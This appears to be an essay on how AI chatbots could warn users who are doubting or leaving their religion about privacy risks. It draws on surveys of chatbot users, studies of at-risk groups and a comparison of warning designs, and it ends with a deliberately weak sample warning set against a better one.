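Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened 3,270 British adults and analysed the answers of 906 who used chatbots at least once a week. Of those, 53.8 percent did not know that companies could use their chats to train models, and 76.5 percent were not sure whether they could opt out. The survey ran in June and July 2024, so awareness may have grown since. It asked about training, which is a smaller danger to someone leaving their religion than a police request for their chats.

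People confide in ChatGPT even when they distrust its privacy. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Eighty-two percent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average they doubted that their chats would stay private. Yet 47 percent had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35 percent their finances.

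Tran and colleagues also asked each person to judge 30 invented cases of data sharing. People found sharing more acceptable when the user had consented or the company had removed identifying details. The type of recipient (hospital, technology company or government agency) and its country made no detectable difference. For someone leaving Islam, however, the recipient matters most, and a provider that based its warning on what average American users care about could leave out who might receive the data.

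Some users think they have protections that do not exist. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) reports interviews with 21 people who used general chatbots for mental health. Seven wrongly thought that health-privacy law covered their conversations, and 17 had only a vague idea of how companies might store or use them. Some felt reassured because they thought they were "too boring" to interest anyone. A shopkeeper in Karachi who has never posted about religion might think the same.

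Users make opposite mistakes about deletion. Some of the people Kaleva and colleagues interviewed thought they could erase their data by typing a request such as "Delete" into the chat. Other users assume that nothing is ever deleted. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) quotes online posts from people who suspect that ChatGPT only hides deleted chats. OpenAI does keep deleted chats, but under its rules normally for no more than 30 days. According to *Beyond PII* (2025), an earlier study by Malki and colleagues found that people made little use of chatbots' privacy controls and often misjudged what deletion and opting out would do.

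About half the participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) wanted to know who could access their conversations, and one wanted independent proof that the company had deleted them. Participants in Kaleva and colleagues' study suggested showing users a notice before they send a sensitive question.

### How a warning could do harm

Article 18 protects a person who is only wondering whether to leave a religion, and a frightening warning might stop her from discussing it with the chatbot. The best-known evidence of such a chilling effect is a 2016 study by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney. He examined Wikipedia traffic around June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Visits to articles on terrorism-related subjects fell abruptly after the leaks, although reading them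 was legal. Page counts can't show why any particular reader stayed away, and those readers had seen news stories, not a warning on the page.

Kaleva and colleagues interviewed people from American states that ban abortion and from states that do not, which provides a newer and closer comparison. Six participants from states with bans said they avoided asking chatbots about abortion, while two had asked or would ask. In states where abortion is legal, five would ask and four would not. The sample is too small to give reliable rates, but it shows that fear can affect people who face little legal danger themselves.

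None of them needed a warning to become afraid, and vague fear was enough to have a chilling effect. An accurate warning might even reduce that effect for some people by showing them what they can ask without giving themselves away. For others, staying silent is the right decision, and a warning has worked if it persuades a woman whose brother reads her phone every night not to type. Providers should worry more about people who could have asked safely but gave up.

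A warning may also assume the wrong religion or country. A message in Arabic about losing faith could come from a Copt in Cairo or a Muslim in Paris, and a VPN can hide the user's real country. Even a correct guess can alarm the user. One participant in Kaleva and colleagues' study feared that someone could use her internet address to work out that a person in Texas was looking up abortion. A chatbot that names the user's country unasked appears to confirm that fear.

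Advising users to delete a chatbot's memories can falsely reassure them. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) tested commercial assistants after erasing everything they had remembered about a user and found that they could still reveal private details. In one test, the leakage rate was 26.7 percent for ChatGPT, 0.6 percent for Claude and zero for Gemini. Under a second set of conditions, the rates were 14.5, 3.1 and 4.9 percent, so each assistant leaked in at least one test. Life events, a category that could easily include a conversion, leaked most often in the first test.

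If the chatbot writes a warning, it stays in the log. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) gives an example in which a Gemini user removed every message that mentioned Paris, but the rest of the conversation still indicated where the user was. Similarly, someone might remove her own sentence about belief but leave the chatbot's reply that apostasy is a crime in her country. ChatGPT does not let users remove a single prompt without deleting the whole conversation.

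### Lessons from people who already live with surveillance

Researchers have studied at-risk users for years, though seldom people leaving a religion. In *SoK* (2021), Warford, Matthews and colleagues reviewed 85 papers on groups such as activists, refugees and survivors of domestic abuse. They advise that a product that warns people about a threat should also give them clear next steps and guide them through them. Safe default settings matter as well, because people in danger often have more urgent needs than digital security. For example, a young man who fears being thrown out of the house tonight is unlikely to read several help pages.

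Warford and colleagues also criticise the assumption that each phone has one user. In South Asia, for example, families often expect women to share their devices. A warning on a shared phone may be read by the person the user fears. The review suggests that people in this position might benefit from digital traces ambiguous enough to let them plausibly deny what they were doing. This supports wording the warning generally enough to fit a question about debt or illness as well as one about religion.

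Rifat, Das and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 people in Dhaka and Khulna for *The Politics of Fear and the Experience of Bangladeshi Religious Minority Communities*. Atheists could take part, but the listed participants had Hindu, Buddhist or Christian backgrounds, so the study provides little direct evidence about people who have left Islam. It does report that attackers killed several prominent Bangladeshis around 2015 for their critical views on religion.

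These interviewees read the reactions and comments under a post to judge whether speaking was safe. Several worried about members of the majority community watching them online, and some people kept secret profiles. A warning that mentions only governments would leave out the classmate or neighbour who worries them most. A private chat with a chatbot also has no reactions or comments to read, so a person who is good at sensing danger on Facebook may feel safer there than she is.

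One woman in the study said that when a post hurt her, she kept quiet in public and wrote privately to a friend. Someone without such a friend may be using the chatbot for the same purpose, and a warning that only tells them to stop takes away that private outlet.

*Digital Security Under Compound Threats* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful study for deciding when to warn users. It draws on interviews with 19 undocumented North Koreans living in north-east China. They had grown up with neighbours who informed on them, so they understood the danger of being overheard or having a phone searched, but they found it harder to imagine copies on a distant server. Fourteen turned off Wi-Fi to avoid being located and cleared chats from their phones, and one could hardly believe that Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, might still have a copy of a deleted chat.

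Caution also faded with time. Two long-term residents had relaxed because they had learned which precautions mattered, but six had relaxed only because nothing bad had happened, a pattern Meng and colleagues call "erosive habituation". The accounts are retrospective and the sample is small, but the same thing could easily happen with chatbots. After typing her doubts for six months without trouble, a user may conclude that the chatbot is safe, when nobody has yet had a reason to take her phone. A single notice at sign-up will not correct that belief.

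Telling people to stay offline can also keep them from finding help. One man used a phone that could only make calls, and he learned during the interview that an organisation in his city had been helping defectors for years. Meng and colleagues recommend telling users what a precaution protects, what it leaves exposed and what they must control for it to work. By that standard, a chatbot that suggests deleting chats should also explain that this clears the list on the phone but leaves the provider's copy for a time, and that it helps only if the user also controls the account and any other device signed in to it.

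### Four ways to deliver a warning

The ratings in this table are judgements, since none of these studies compared the four designs.

| Design | Timing | Accuracy | False alarms | Traces left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at sign-up | Perhaps months too early | Exact on the day, then goes out of date | None, because everyone sees it | None that singles out the user |
| Standing privacy indicator | Always visible, so easy to stop noticing | High, if the app reads the account's real settings | None | None in the conversation |
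| Warning when the topic arises | Best, but often after the first revealing message | Good if the provider writes it, poor if the model improvises | Many, such as students and novelists | Stays in the log unless the app shows it without saving it |
| Answer only when the user asks | Good for those who ask, useless for those who don't think to | Depends on what the provider has told the model | None | The question itself shows that the user was worried |

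A sign-up notice is the easiest warning for a provider to defend in court, but probably the least useful to someone doubting their religion. If the chatbot explains the risks only when asked, it avoids frightening users who haven't asked, but it doesn't help those who wrongly believe that a health-privacy law protects them, because they see no reason to ask. Providers should still make sure the answers are correct, since a user who does ask may act on the reply at once.

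A warning triggered by the topic appears closest to the moment when a user might disclose something risky. Some evidence suggests that a warning at this point can change behaviour. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) tested a privacy panel inside a chatbot, and seven participants said the study had made them think more about privacy or take more care over what they typed. One had begun to remove or falsify private details before sending a prompt. But the researchers had asked participants to censor data as part of the task, and people may report more caution than they later show.

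A warning triggered by the topic needs software that recognises religious doubt. If the provider records each time the warning appears, it will have a list of suspected apostates. The check should therefore run on the user's device, ideally before the message is sent, and the app should keep no record of the result.

False alarms are less of a problem here than in police surveillance, because a student who sees the notice unnecessarily loses only a few seconds. They also give users some privacy. If the same words appear for questions about health, sexuality, immigration, religion and trouble with the law, someone who sees the notice over a user's shoulder learns very little. People pay less attention to security warnings they have seen many times, so showing the notice once per conversation is probably enough.

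The best arrangement would combine three of the designs. The app would always display a small privacy indicator, show a notice that isn't saved when a sensitive topic first comes up, and give the model current facts to share with users who ask. Until providers build this, the model's reply may be the only warning a user gets.

### A weak warning and a better one

Suppose a user in Saudi Arabia writes, "I no longer believe; what should I do?" A weak warning might read:

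> You appear to be in Saudi Arabia, where leaving Islam is punishable by death. Because you are an ex-Muslim, I advise against discussing this online. Your chats are private and we permanently erase deleted chats after 30 days, so I recommend deleting this conversation now and using a VPN.

A better one might read:

> Someone who opens your phone or account may be able to read this chat. The company that runs this service may also have a copy, which staff could review or a government could ask for. I can't tell how long the company will keep this chat, but the app's privacy page should give the current rules. Deleting the chat removes it from your list, but the company's copy may last longer, and any screenshots will remain. I can still help if you leave out names, places and family details. You don't have to decide anything or tell anyone today. Would you like to talk about how you feel,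 or about something practical?

The weak version assumes that the user is an ex-Muslim in Saudi Arabia, though she named no religion or country, and "I no longer believe" might not even concern God. The better version is neutral enough to suit a worried Mormon in Utah equally well. But if the user asks what could happen to her, the chatbot should explain the law plainly, including any death penalty, because she may be about to confide in someone who would report her.

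Wrongly promising that chats will be deleted within 30 days is a harder mistake to avoid. A language model learns about its provider mostly from text written before its training ended, and it can't inspect the company's servers. A version of ChatGPT trained before May 2025 could have continued to make that promise while a court order was forcing OpenAI to keep deleted chats.

The provider can put its current policy in the system prompt, the instructions the model receives at the start of a conversation. That would fix an outdated policy, but the model would still lack information about whether a safety system had flagged this chat or a legal hold covered the account. A secrecy order could stop the provider from giving that information even to its own model. The user might also have reached the model through another company's app, with different rules. It is therefore better for the chatbot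 to say what information it lacks and refer the user to the privacy page for the general rule.

The weak version also says "Delete this conversation now", which suggests that deletion solves the problem, whereas the better version explains what will remain after deletion. The weak version recommends a VPN without mentioning its limits or legal risks. Leaving out names and places is free, legal everywhere and helpful no matter who reads the conversation, although it can't protect someone if a relative already has their phone.

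The weak version also ends the conversation, which turns a frightened person away just as she asks for help. The better version mentions her phone before the government, because a relative can pick up the phone that night. It says she doesn't have to tell anyone yet, which may protect her more than any privacy setting, and offers to continue the conversation. It asks what kind of help she wants, but not where she lives or what her family is like.

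At more than a hundred words, this warning is still long for someone who is upset. If the model writes it, the saved chat will also show that the subject seemed sensitive. A model that has no unsaved panel could give a much shorter warning: "Someone with your phone, or the company behind this service, may be able to read this. You can leave out names and places, and we can still talk it through."
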